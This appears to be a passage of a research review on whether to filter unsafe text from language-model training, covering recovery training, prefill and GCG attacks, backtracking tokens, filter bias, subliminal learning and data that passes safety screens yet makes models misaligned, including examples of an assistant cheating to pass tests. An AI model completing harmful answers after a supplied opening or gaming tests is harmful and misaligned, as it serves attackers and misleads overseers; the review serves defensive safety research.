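This kind of training also works only if the policy can stay within the data, and the researchers' safety guarantee assumes that some policy can. If another car pushes the policy's car into a gap in the data, as the slick floor pushed the robot in the corridor, every action there has the same assumed value, so pessimism gives the policy no reason to prefer steering back. The training therefore teaches a policy to avoid danger but not to recover from it.

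Deleting single steps instead of whole runs can help with cloning too, because it keeps the good actions in bad runs. By filtering each action separately, Grigsby and Qi trained strong policies on data with almost 65 poor actions for every expert one. In the same experiments, plain cloning often failed to learn even when all the data came from expert and near-expert policies. They suggest that the cause was either drift into unfamiliar states or the mixture of several policies' habits. If it was drift, clean data alone did not prevent it.

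### Robots that practice

The robotics company Physical Intelligence deliberately trains on failures. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method for training a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's arms. The robot first learns a task from human demonstrations. It then practices, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.

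A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. Its predictions show where an attempt started to go wrong. If a robot folds half a shirt well and then drops it, the early actions can still get a good rating. RECAP adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input depending on the rating, and trains on every attempt. When the robot is in use, the model always gets the positive label. This is conditional training, with a label for each action instead of each document. The researchers chose it over advantage-weighted regression because that method discards much of the data or gives it very little weight.

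RECAP always labels the operator's corrections as positive. Like the expert's answers in DAgger, these corrections begin in states that the robot's own mistakes produced. In theory, they should be enough. Amin and colleagues found them useful for fixing large mistakes but doubt that they are sufficient on their own. The operator disrupts the robot's movement by taking over, operators vary in quality, and corrections do little to improve speed.

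On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. But these gains are measured against versions that had no practice data. The final model learned from its own successes, its failures and the operators' corrections, so the gains don't show how much the failures contributed.

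### Failed runs in language-model training

A language model is pretrained on the true preceding text but generates from its own earlier words, so its errors can compound as well. Ross and his colleagues tested a simple case of this with a model that read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. The model identified 83.6% of test letters when it was trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when it was trained with its own guess at that letter, as in DAgger. A model that ignored the previous letter identified 82%, so training with correct letters gave less than half the improvement that training with guesses did.

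Developers who fine-tune agents often drop failed runs, but the effect depends on what they count as a failure. A filter like *Marathoner*'s, which checks only the final result, keeps runs in which the agent repaired its mistakes. If the filter rejected every run with a wrong step, the agent would have no examples of repair. A developer could also use part of a failed run by cutting it off just after the mistake, having a person or a stronger model continue from there, and training only on the continuation. Reflection AI does something similar with conversations, training Beam on recoveries that follow harmful turns.

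Failed runs can also serve as examples to avoid. Yu used runs that broke the security policy this way in an experiment with a tool-using agent, which is the closest parallel to TraC among language-model agents. However, Yu measured how often the agent broke the policy, not what it did afterward.

In TraC's ablation, unsafe runs helped when used alongside good ones but were nearly useless alone. The evidence on reasoning models is similar. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues and in *Mirage or Method?* suggest that training on wrong answers alone suits models that are already fairly good at the task.

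To test recovery directly, researchers would have to start agents partway through a failing run, such as just after a command has deleted the wrong folder. They could compare agents fine-tuned on the same number of steps from error-free runs, all successful runs including those with repairs, or successful and failed runs together. If the error-free group restored the folder as often as the others, dropping every flawed run would not have hurt recovery.

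### When safe runs are enough

Safe runs can teach recovery if some of them include it. A developer can check this by listing the main hazards and counting how many of the remaining runs come close to each one and recover. A filter based on the final result or the total cost will usually leave some of these runs. A filter that rejects any contact with a hazard removes most of them, and collecting more runs of the same kind won't replace them, as the extra laps in the kart game showed.

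Safe runs that contain no recoveries can also be enough if the policy reliably stays in the states they cover. This is most realistic when runs are short, when nothing else can push the policy off course, and when the training method accounts for later consequences and steers the policy away from states missing from the data. A robot arm working alone behind a fence might meet these conditions, but a car in traffic doesn't, because other drivers can put it in positions its policy would never have chosen.

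For a car, the developer has to supply the missing states another way, such as through edited recordings, simulation or corrections from an expert. None of these requires the policy to copy a bad action. Language models are in a similar position because a user can give them any text, including the first lines of a harmful answer.

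## Can a language model stop after it has begun a harmful answer?

A language model chooses each word to fit the words before it, including its own. If its answer to a request for bomb instructions already begins "Sure, here are the steps", the steps are the natural continuation. Most safety training includes no examples of stopping at that point. Safety data usually pair a harmful request with a complete refusal, because a person writing example answers has no reason to start explaining how to build a bomb and then decline.

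A prefill attack starts a model on a harmful answer by supplying the opening words. A model can also start one by chance. Models usually pick words at random according to their probabilities, and an unlikely first word can lead into an answer that the model would otherwise have refused.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They gave 330 harmful requests to the base model of Llama 2, which had no safety training, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. When they made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had evidently learned from ordinary text that an answer that begins as a refusal continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making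 those opening words likely. The chat model, which had been through safety training, began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then compared the two models along the text of harmful answers, measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. If x is the request and h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer h, then

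P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can stop a model from starting harmful answers without teaching it to stop once one has begun. In the extreme case, the model never starts a harmful answer but always completes one that someone else has started. Llama 2's chat model was partway to this extreme. It gave almost no harmful answers on its own, but 42.1% of its answers were harmful when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% were harmful when they supplied the first forty.

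*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why training on refusals acts mostly on their opening tokens. The gradient of the training loss at a token shrinks toward zero as the model's probability for that token approaches 1. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The proof covers an idealized case in which predictions are near-certain, whereas probabilities of around 0.5 are more realistic for ordinary prose.

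The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow safety training comes from selected models and doesn't show that post-training changes only style. Some newer methods affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. *SAVeR²* (2026) found that reasoning-based safety training changed a model's predictions throughout its responses to harmful requests. But the weakness is still common. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), five models given an opening of 5 to 25 tokens completed harmful answers 49.6% of the time on average, and 21.7% of the time after the paper's training.

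### Training on recoveries

To fix this, Qi and colleagues added the missing examples to the training data. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone, and otherwise they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. The harmful tokens had a weight of 0 in the loss, so the model wasn't trained to write them. The combined examples read strangely, like a list of instructions that breaks off into an apology, which helps explain why ordinary safety data lack them. The researchers also mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's other behavior.

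When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with forty tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also became more resistant to attacks that don't supply an opening. On the same requests, the success rate of the automated GCG attack roughly halved, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate in a helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

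The original model had no extra safety training, so some of this gain could have come from training on 256 more refusals. Lyu and colleagues ran the missing control, fine-tuning the same chat model on the same safety data with clean refusals only. They also tested what happens when harmful text appears partway through a refusal instead of at the start.

| Fine-tuning examples | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 partway through | 100 partway through |
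|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text at varying points | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on more clean refusals still left the model very vulnerable, so the recovery examples must account for nearly all of the improvement. But the model recovered best in the kind of situation it was trained on. Training on harmful openings helped less when the harmful text came later, and every method did worse as the harmful text got longer.

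The decline continues beyond 100 tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took a version of Gemma 2 trained with Qi and colleagues' method and tested it on answers that already began with 500 tokens of harmful text. It refused to continue 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The original model almost never refused, so the training still helped a great deal but was no longer reliable.

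The models in that study could still detect the harm. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and trained a linear classifier on the model's activations at that point. The classifier separated harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy. Stopping the answer whenever the classifier detected harm blocked nearly all harmful continuations, even after 2,500 tokens. In many models, letting the answer continue from the inserted marker alone produced a refusal. So the models mostly failed to respond to harm that they did represent. However, someone who downloads the model can run it without such a check.

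### Taking back the harmful text

A refusal in the middle of an answer leaves the harmful beginning on the screen. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gave models a reset token. When a model produces it, the software shows the user only the text that follows. The hidden text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help it write a safer one.

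The safety training used 1,367 requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, along with about nine times as many examples of ordinary help. A safety classifier found a point at which each unsafe answer had become recognizably harmful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model was given the unsafe answer up to that point and learned to produce the reset token, followed by the safe answer. The loss excluded the unsafe opening, as in Qi and colleagues' method.

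Direct preference optimization then trained the model on pairs of answers. In some pairs, the preferred answer began unsafely, reset and ended safely, while the rejected one began with the same words and continued unsafely. The shared opening cancels out of the comparison, so the loss doesn't directly reward the model for starting unsafely. Other pairs penalized the model for resetting a safe answer and replacing it with an unsafe one.

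The preference training was essential. After supervised fine-tuning alone, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters used the reset token in only 0.2% of its answers to harmful requests. After preference training, it used the token in 49.9%. It then gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same two stages of training without resets. For the smaller Gemma 2 model, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without.

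The difference was much larger under attack. When the researchers supplied a harmful opening, the attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Llama with resets and 85.0% without. An attack designed to prevent resets succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% against the ordinary model. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each request, the Llama model with resets gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of requests, and the ordinary model to 66%. Recovery training clearly reduces unsafe answers that occur by chance as well as those caused by attacks, though 16% is still high.

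Since the ordinary Llama model answered only about 5% of the requests unsafely, many of the resets were probably unnecessary. On harmful requests, they made users wait about a second longer and reduced the useful output per second by 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown at a similar level of safety. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

Discarding a whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is toxic. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore trains a model to go back to a point within the answer and replace only the bad part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model output the type of violation and then the number of tokens to go back.

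### Harmful answers from harmless facts

All these methods act after pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data*, from a group at Tsinghua University, starts earlier. It uses a synthetic world of drugs and their effects to show why a model may still need to recover from a harmful start even if its pretraining data is clean. A forward statement, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", counts as harmless because a patient may need to know about side effects. Only a reverse statement about an unsafe outcome, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B", counts as harmful, because a would-be poisoner could use it to choose a drug.

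After refusal training, all the models refused direct harmful requests. But even with the harmful statements deleted from pretraining, attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time when they supplied the opening of the answer and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning.

To name a harmful drug, the filtered model had to combine two things. Forward statements linked drug B to heart failure, and reverse statements about safe outcomes, such as "lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A", taught it to go from an outcome to a drug. Learning to predict an outcome from a drug doesn't by itself teach a model the reverse, but the pretraining text probably made this step easier, because some of it mentioned a drug and its outcome together without saying which caused which. The filter had nothing harmful left to delete, because the harm came from combining facts that are each worth knowing.

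Deleting every statement about unsafe outcomes brought both attack rates close to zero, but general accuracy fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. This drop may reflect only the missing facts rather than broader damage, because the accuracy test includes questions about drugs' unsafe effects, which this model was never trained on. If the test's three types of question count equally, a model that missed all of those questions and did as well as before on the rest would score about 49%. The loss is still serious for a medical assistant, which would be unable to warn a patient about a dangerous drug combination.

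The paper's own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, deletes only the harmful reverse statements and adds regular judgments of whether the preceding text is safe. Attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time when they supplied the opening of the answer and 2.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. General accuracy was 75.0%. The method worked less well when the researchers added the judgments only in post-training, with attacks that supplied the opening succeeding 44.2% of the time.

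### Safety judgments throughout the training text

To test the method on real text, the researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They split each page into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to judge each one. Each passage is followed by a short label, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. An end-of-text token follows each unsafe label, so the model learns to judge what it has written and to stop if it is unsafe. The supervised fine-tuning data had the same labels.

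The table shows the share of responses that another model judged to comply with a harmful request, even partly.

| Where the judgments appeared | Harmful opening supplied | GCG attack, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG attack, AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

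Most of the improvement comes from including judgments in fine-tuning. Including them only in pretraining didn't help, presumably because ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to answer without them. Including them in both stages more than halved the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer, compared with fine-tuning alone. SafeLM, which was pretrained on filtered and rewritten data, did about as badly against these attacks as the model with no judgments, with 60.9% of them succeeding.

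Part of the benefit came from better recognition of unsafe responses. The model with judgments only in fine-tuning identified 80.35% of them, while the model with judgments in both stages identified 91.22%. Its precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were right, was slightly lower, at 94.89% compared with 97.75%. The method had little effect on general knowledge or instruction following, and the model showed no sign of refusing harmless requests more often.

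Frequent judgments seem to help. In a smaller model, harmful openings succeeded 21% of the time with a judgment every 100 words, 27% with one every 200, and 39% with one every 300, though the rate fell to 33% with one every 1,000. Even when judgments are frequent, the model may write a few harmful words or half a sentence before it stops, and a judgment, unlike a reset, doesn't remove that text.

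The fine-tuning data for these models already included recovery examples of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed. The model without judgments still complied 64.2% of the time after a harmful opening, whereas Qi and colleagues reported rates below 5%. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Qi and colleagues started from a larger chat model with extensive safety training and the two studies used different judges. But a developer can't assume that adding some recovery examples to a large fine-tuning set will be enough.

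### When outsiders control the model

The low success rates for harmful requests after fine-tuning depend on who runs the model. The researchers assumed that a customer uploads data and the company does the training, so the company can mix about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and make every answer start with the token that opens a safety judgment. Under these conditions, harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time after fine-tuning on math problems and 7% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

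Without the two protections, the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it without them, so the method offers little defense for open-weight models. The researchers tried including a short hint in each judgment about what comes next. The hint made the model more resistant to attacks through the prompt, but the rate after unprotected math fine-tuning was still 33.5%.

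Recovery examples have the same weakness. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 88.9% for Qi and colleagues' original chat model and to 55.2% for the version trained on recoveries. They reduced the original model's rate to 4.6% by limiting how far fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of an answer, but this also requires the defender to control the fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore biological knowledge that filtering had removed. An attacker has to supply that missing knowledge, whereas fine-tuning on data that merely lacks examples of stopping can erase a model's habit of stopping.

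### Does recovery need real unsafe text?

The recovery methods use unsafe text as context without training the model to imitate it. A developer can therefore teach recovery without rewarding the model for producing harm, but the model still has to read some unsafe text.

A model does seem to need unsafe beginnings in training to learn to correct them. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. During reinforcement learning, they started some of the reasoning with text from another model and rewarded only a good final answer. On the same harmful requests, unsafe beginnings made the trained model safer than reinforcement learning without supplied beginnings did, while safe beginnings made it less safe. A model given a safe beginning can get the reward by continuing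 it, so it doesn't learn to correct anything.

In that experiment, safety generally improved as the unsafe text grew from 100 to 500 words, then declined at 700. Starting every harmful request with unsafe reasoning worked less well than starting only some of them that way, because the model then never practiced beginning safely by itself. When half of the examples began with unsafe reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers after unsafe reasoning 98.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% after the same reinforcement learning without supplied beginnings. Unsafe text from a dissimilar model also worked.

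These results support keeping some unsafe text for post-training. We can infer much less from them about pretraining, because the models had presumably all been pretrained on plenty of harmful text before they were trained to recover from it. A few hundred short examples may have been enough for Llama 2 only because it had already learned to recognize harm. The synthetic medical world is some evidence against this, since the judgments worked there without any harmful reverse statements in pretraining, although that model's pretraining data still described the unsafe outcomes.

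A useful experiment would compare two base models, one pretrained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with harmful passages replaced by harmless ones from the same sites. Researchers would fine-tune four copies of each model, using the same number of examples for each copy. One copy would be trained on immediate refusals, one on harmless answers that break off into a refusal, one on short harmful openings followed by a refusal, and one on long harmful passages followed by a refusal. The harmless answers that break off would show whether the model was learning to detect harm or only to interrupt itself. The tests would need to include harmful openings much longer than those in training, types of harm left out of fine-tuning, and ordinary requests to check for needless interruptions.

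If, after training on short openings, the filtered model recovered from unfamiliar types of harm as well as the unfiltered one, developers could remove harmful text from pretraining and keep a small amount for this later training. If it recovered only from the types it had practiced, a few hundred corrections couldn't replace the text removed from pretraining.

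## What filters remove by mistake and what they miss

Filters delete some harmless documents and miss some harmful ones. Alternatives that keep the unsafe examples, such as labeling, rewriting and steering, don't avoid these errors, because they usually rely on the same kinds of classifiers to decide what is unsafe.

### What a word list deleted from C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what a word list had removed from C4, the web collection that Longpre, Li and colleagues later used in their experiments. C4's creators had deleted every page containing any word on the list. The list was originally made to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions.

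The word list removed 30 million of 395 million pages. These were 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because the deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, so deleting every page that contains one removes long pages disproportionately, whatever their subject.

When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. In a small sample read by hand, 36% of the deleted pages that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

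The researchers also estimated each page's dialect, using a model that links word use in 60 million tweets to census data. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4. Because the model was trained on tweets, it may have mislabeled some casual pages as minority dialects, and casual pages contain more swearing. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

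### What happened to the models

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured how filtering changes the model. They trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and three more on filtered versions of C4, which excluded every document that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. These filters kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

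The strictest filter reduced toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.44 to 0.17, but the filtered model predicted web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third its size. Filtering also raised the loss more on Wikipedia sentences about female actors than on those about male actors, though the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

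A threshold of 0.05 is extreme. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or higher, so nearly all of the text it deleted must have been harmless. The milder threshold of 0.2 raised the loss on the least toxic documents only from 2.30 to 2.33.

The same classifier errors distorted the evaluation. When Perspective API gave a high score to text from the most heavily detoxified models, human raters usually disagreed. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who uses the same classifier to filter and evaluate may remove mentions of gay people and count the result as a reduction in toxicity.

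Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar harm from four methods applied to GPT-2 after pretraining. One fine-tuned the model on comments labeled non-toxic, and the other three used a classifier or a second model to guide or select its output. With a method that steers the model's activations, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. Another method had adjustable strength. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on matching tweets in white-aligned English when the strength was zero, and almost 400 times that on the matching tweets at the strongest setting.

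Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels used to train the classifiers. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the names of those groups as a sign of abuse.

These older papers studied small models that had no training as assistants, so their figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem today. But the cause remains wherever developers still filter data with word lists or classifiers trained on biased labels.

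### Seven filters on a newer crawl

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on about 500,000 web pages from August 2024. They identified the real people named on each page, grouped them by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The table shows results for five of the filters.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
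|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men. With Perspective API, at the high threshold of 0.8, the gap was too small to matter much. Some of the removals were probably correct, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor. The researchers had no human labels to separate correct removals from mistakes. They also counted only people with an entry in the Wikidata database, so the study can't show how the filters affect ordinary people or dialects.

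Quality filters cannot replace safety filters. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful, so the harmful share of the remaining text rose by about a quarter.

### Why most deleted documents can be harmless

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1% of a million documents are unsafe, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It deletes 9,000 unsafe documents and 49,500 harmless ones, or 5.5 harmless documents for each unsafe one. In general the ratio is

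f · (1 − p) / (r · p)

where p is the unsafe share, r is the share of unsafe documents the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless documents it flags. To bring the ratio down to one, the developer would need f to be about 0.9%. If only one document in a thousand were unsafe, the original classifier would delete 55 harmless documents for each unsafe one.

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues added a hateful sentence after the opening text of each document and flagged the document if a language model assigned that sentence a high probability. Eleven colleagues then read a sample. Of the flagged documents in it, 9.4% were harmful, 83.2% were harmless, and 5.9% described or argued against hateful views. The final filter used a stricter cutoff and removed 3.7% of the data, so its error rate may have been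 lower.

Losing 5% of harmless text matters because the mistakes fall unevenly. Text that described or opposed hateful views was seven times as common among the documents proposed for deletion as among the rest. Pages that discuss harm without promoting it, such as news reports and suicide prevention advice, are also common. *Towards Safer Pretraining* calls these pages "topical" and found three times as many of them as toxic pages in C4 (6.8% and 2.1%).

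Suppose 50,000 of the million documents discuss harm responsibly and the classifier flags 60% of them. Those 30,000 documents make up most of the 49,500 mistakes. The overall error rate is still 5%, but the filter has removed most of the text that could have taught the model how people recognize and respond to harm. Anyone who wants to keep unsafe text so that models learn to recognize harm should worry about this loss at least as much as about the 9,000 unsafe documents the filter correctly deleted.

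### Traits that pass through harmless text

A content filter screens documents by their meaning, but a model can also learn from patterns that mean nothing to a reader. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls, had it continue number sequences, and discarded any answer that wasn't a plain list of numbers. A fresh copy of the same model, the "student", came to prefer owls too after they fine-tuned it on the remaining answers.

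The work has since appeared in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the teacher's written reasoning had the same effect, even though the researchers had kept only correct and harmless examples.

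A better content classifier would probably not have helped. Cloud and colleagues tried to find the hidden traits by asking language models and by reading many examples themselves, and neither approach worked reliably. They attribute the transfer to the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. They prove that one sufficiently small training step on any output from the teacher moves such a student toward the teacher. When the two came from different base models, the trait usually didn't transfer. The danger is therefore greatest when a developer trains a model on text from a closely related model, which is common. The proof doesn't apply to web pages that people wrote.

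Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how complex a change they can make. In one experiment, a student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters, and it mostly disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training.

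This is good evidence against treating every number list from a biased model as dangerous. But "artifact" may be too strong a word. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier, and a later experiment produced it with full fine-tuning, though in most runs it faded as training continued.

A filter can also miss harm in text with ordinary meaning. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data that passed a safety screen but still made a small research model misaligned.

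### When clean data makes hidden harm stronger

Under some conditions, adding a large amount of good data strengthens the effect of a few bad examples, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for as long on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, so the extra training steps don't explain the result.

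Their explanation is that the first student couldn't tell what the hidden trait belonged to. Every bad example contained both the number task and the name, and training attributed the trait to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contained the task without the trait, so only the name was left. In a simple regression model of this process, the share of the trait that appears when someone mentions Michael is

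L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂))

where n₁ is the number of bad examples, n₂ is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean ones are to the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 bad examples give L = 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean ones. Unrelated clean data, with q = 0, leaves L at 0.03.

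The effect also occurred with misaligned behavior. The bad examples showed an assistant cheating to pass a test, under a system prompt that told it passing was its only goal. After training on 970 such examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt and was 4.5% under a normal one. The rates after training are the highest from each run, which makes the increase look somewhat larger.

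A developer whose filter catches 80% of the bad examples would replace those with good ones of the same kind. In this experiment, doing so made the model worse under the prompt that the remaining bad examples shared. Removing every bad example would presumably have solved the problem, but no filter catches them all.

Conditional training depends on keeping the "bad" marker out of the prompt, but withholding the exact marker may not be enough. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the trained model still gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time when the prompt only resembled the original, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

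These results come from an image classifier and from fine-tuning two small language models, mostly with LoRA, on data the researchers constructed. The effect appeared only when all the bad examples shared a feature that the clean ones lacked, and it vanished when the researchers removed the names. In the German experiment, it also required about 500 bad examples. Nobody has tested it in pretraining. The researchers suggest standardizing features that reveal where data came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing sources, but they haven't tested this.

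### Filtering by influence

If appearance is a poor guide, a developer could instead estimate what each example does to the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tried this on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Fine-tuning on such advice makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions as well. The influence of an example m on a behavior φ is

−∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(m)

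where ∇φ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase the behavior, ∇ℓ(m) is the gradient of the loss on the example, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. The result estimates how much the behavior would change if the example counted slightly more. Computing H exactly is too expensive, so the researchers used approximations.

They then tested different rules for removing a fifth of the examples, retraining a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times for each rule. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text.

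| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |

Filtering by influence worked better than filtering with WildGuard, but removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered misalignment by only five points. The test also put WildGuard at a disadvantage because every example was openly bad advice. WildGuard classified all of it as unsafe, so it could only rank bad examples against each other. When half of the examples were good advice, the two methods changed the misalignment rate by about the same amount. The experiment therefore doesn't show that filtering by influence can find harmful examples that look safe, which is what developers would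 most need it to do.

To compute the influence scores, the researchers first had to produce a misaligned model and collect its bad answers, so the method can help trace a known problem but not find an unknown one. The scores also depend on the model. Filtering with another model's scores was generally less effective, and on two of the three datasets some models' rankings were negatively correlated.

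### What better filters would fix

Defenders of filtering can reasonably blame many of these failures on crude tools. *Towards Safer Pretraining* trained a classifier called HarmFormer to distinguish toxic pages from those that discuss harmful topics without being toxic. On a public test set from OpenAI, it caught 84% of toxic sentences, compared with 55% for Perspective API. But only 64% of the sentences it flagged were toxic, compared with 82% for Perspective API, so at that setting it would delete more harmless text by mistake. On web pages, most of its false alarms were news reports. The paper leaves training a model on the filtered data to future work.

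When a filter deletes smaller pieces of text, each mistake removes less. C4's word list removed about 1,400 tokens for every page it flagged, even if a single word was responsible. Deleting only the sentence, or only the tokens as Rathi and Radford did with medical text, would have kept most of that text. But a page may then keep a moderator's reply and lose the insult it answers. Leaving the insult in the input but giving it a weight of 0 in the training loss, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this.

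Adding replacement data prevented any loss in detecting offensive language in Prabhumoye and colleagues' experiments. It restores the amount of text, but not necessarily the mix of dialects and subjects. If the new pages come from a pool that has been through the same filter, they will lack the same dialects and subjects, so the developer has to look for those specifically. If the filter has missed a group of bad examples with a shared feature, closely matched replacements could also supply the contrast that Clarke and colleagues warn about.

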